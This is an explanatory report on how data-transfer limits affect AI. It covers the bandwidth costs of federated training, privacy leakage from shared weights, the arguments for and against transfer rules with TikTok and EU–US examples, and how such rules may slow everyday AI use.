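Sending model weights between sites is practical for fine-tuning. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, stored as 16-bit numbers, take up 140 gigabytes and cross a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about two minutes. Sending them both ways in each of 100 rounds adds about six hours.

Training a frontier model this way is much harder. The weights of the 3-terabyte model would take 40 minutes to cross the same link each way. Training on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 60 million takes 250,000 batches, so exchanging weights after every batch would take 38 years. Exchanging them after every 100 batches would take about 140 days, but the sites' models diverge between exchanges, especially when their data differ. A link 100 times faster, which only the richest developers could afford, would allow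 an exchange after every batch in the same 140 days.

Federated learning doesn't fully protect privacy. Someone who sees the updated weights a site shares can sometimes reconstruct parts of the records used to train them. Adding random noise to the weights makes this harder but reduces the model's accuracy. Regulators may also decide that weights containing traces of personal data fall under data transfer rules.

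### The case for the limits

The main privacy argument for limiting transfers is that people lose control of their data once it reaches a country where they have no legal remedy. Promises from the company holding the data are a weak substitute. Duball reports in *Ireland's DPC finalizes TikTok decision with potential data transfer ban* that TikTok repeatedly said it did not store European users' data in China, then admitted that it had stored a limited amount there.

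The security argument for limits is strongest for data that would help a foreign government identify or blackmail people, such as the locations of soldiers or the debts of officials. An adversary can buy such data from ordinary companies. The American rule covers a few sensitive categories, so it can reduce this risk while leaving most data free to move. The security case is weaker for a general rule that data must be stored within the country, because foreign staff may still have access and the country's own authorities can reach the data more easily.

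The benefits and costs are both hard to add up. Demirer and colleagues did not try to value the privacy that the GDPR protects. Scott (2026), in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*, reports that an American official defended the EU–US agreement by citing a $9.8 trillion economic relationship. That figure is a poor guide to what losing the agreement would cost, since much of the trade would continue under other arrangements.

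### Frontier models and everyday use

Limits on data transfers appear to make the use of AI costlier and slower in some countries, but there is little evidence that they slow progress at the frontier. Frontier developers train mostly on public text and model-generated material, and transfer rules seldom restrict either. The data is also easy to move. The Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 carried 80 terabytes, probably enough to hold all the text in the largest training sets of 2024.

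Privacy law affects developers more when it limits whether they may use data at all than when it limits transfers. Ireland's regulator is investigating whether X lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models, according to Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* reports that the American chatbot company Character.AI had not begun training on European users' conversations when it launched in Italy in 2024, though it may have had reasons other than privacy law to wait. Even if American developers lost access to all European conversations, they would still have users in the rest of the world.

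The best evidence on how transfer limits affect AI use is still the drop in data storage and computing among EU companies, which came before the AI boom. A court ruling against the EU–US Data Privacy Framework would allow a better test, but only if it left standard contractual clauses in place. Some European companies send data to American AI providers under the framework, and others already use the clauses. If the first group's use of American models fell in the year after the ruling while the second group's kept growing, the transfer rules would be the likely cause.
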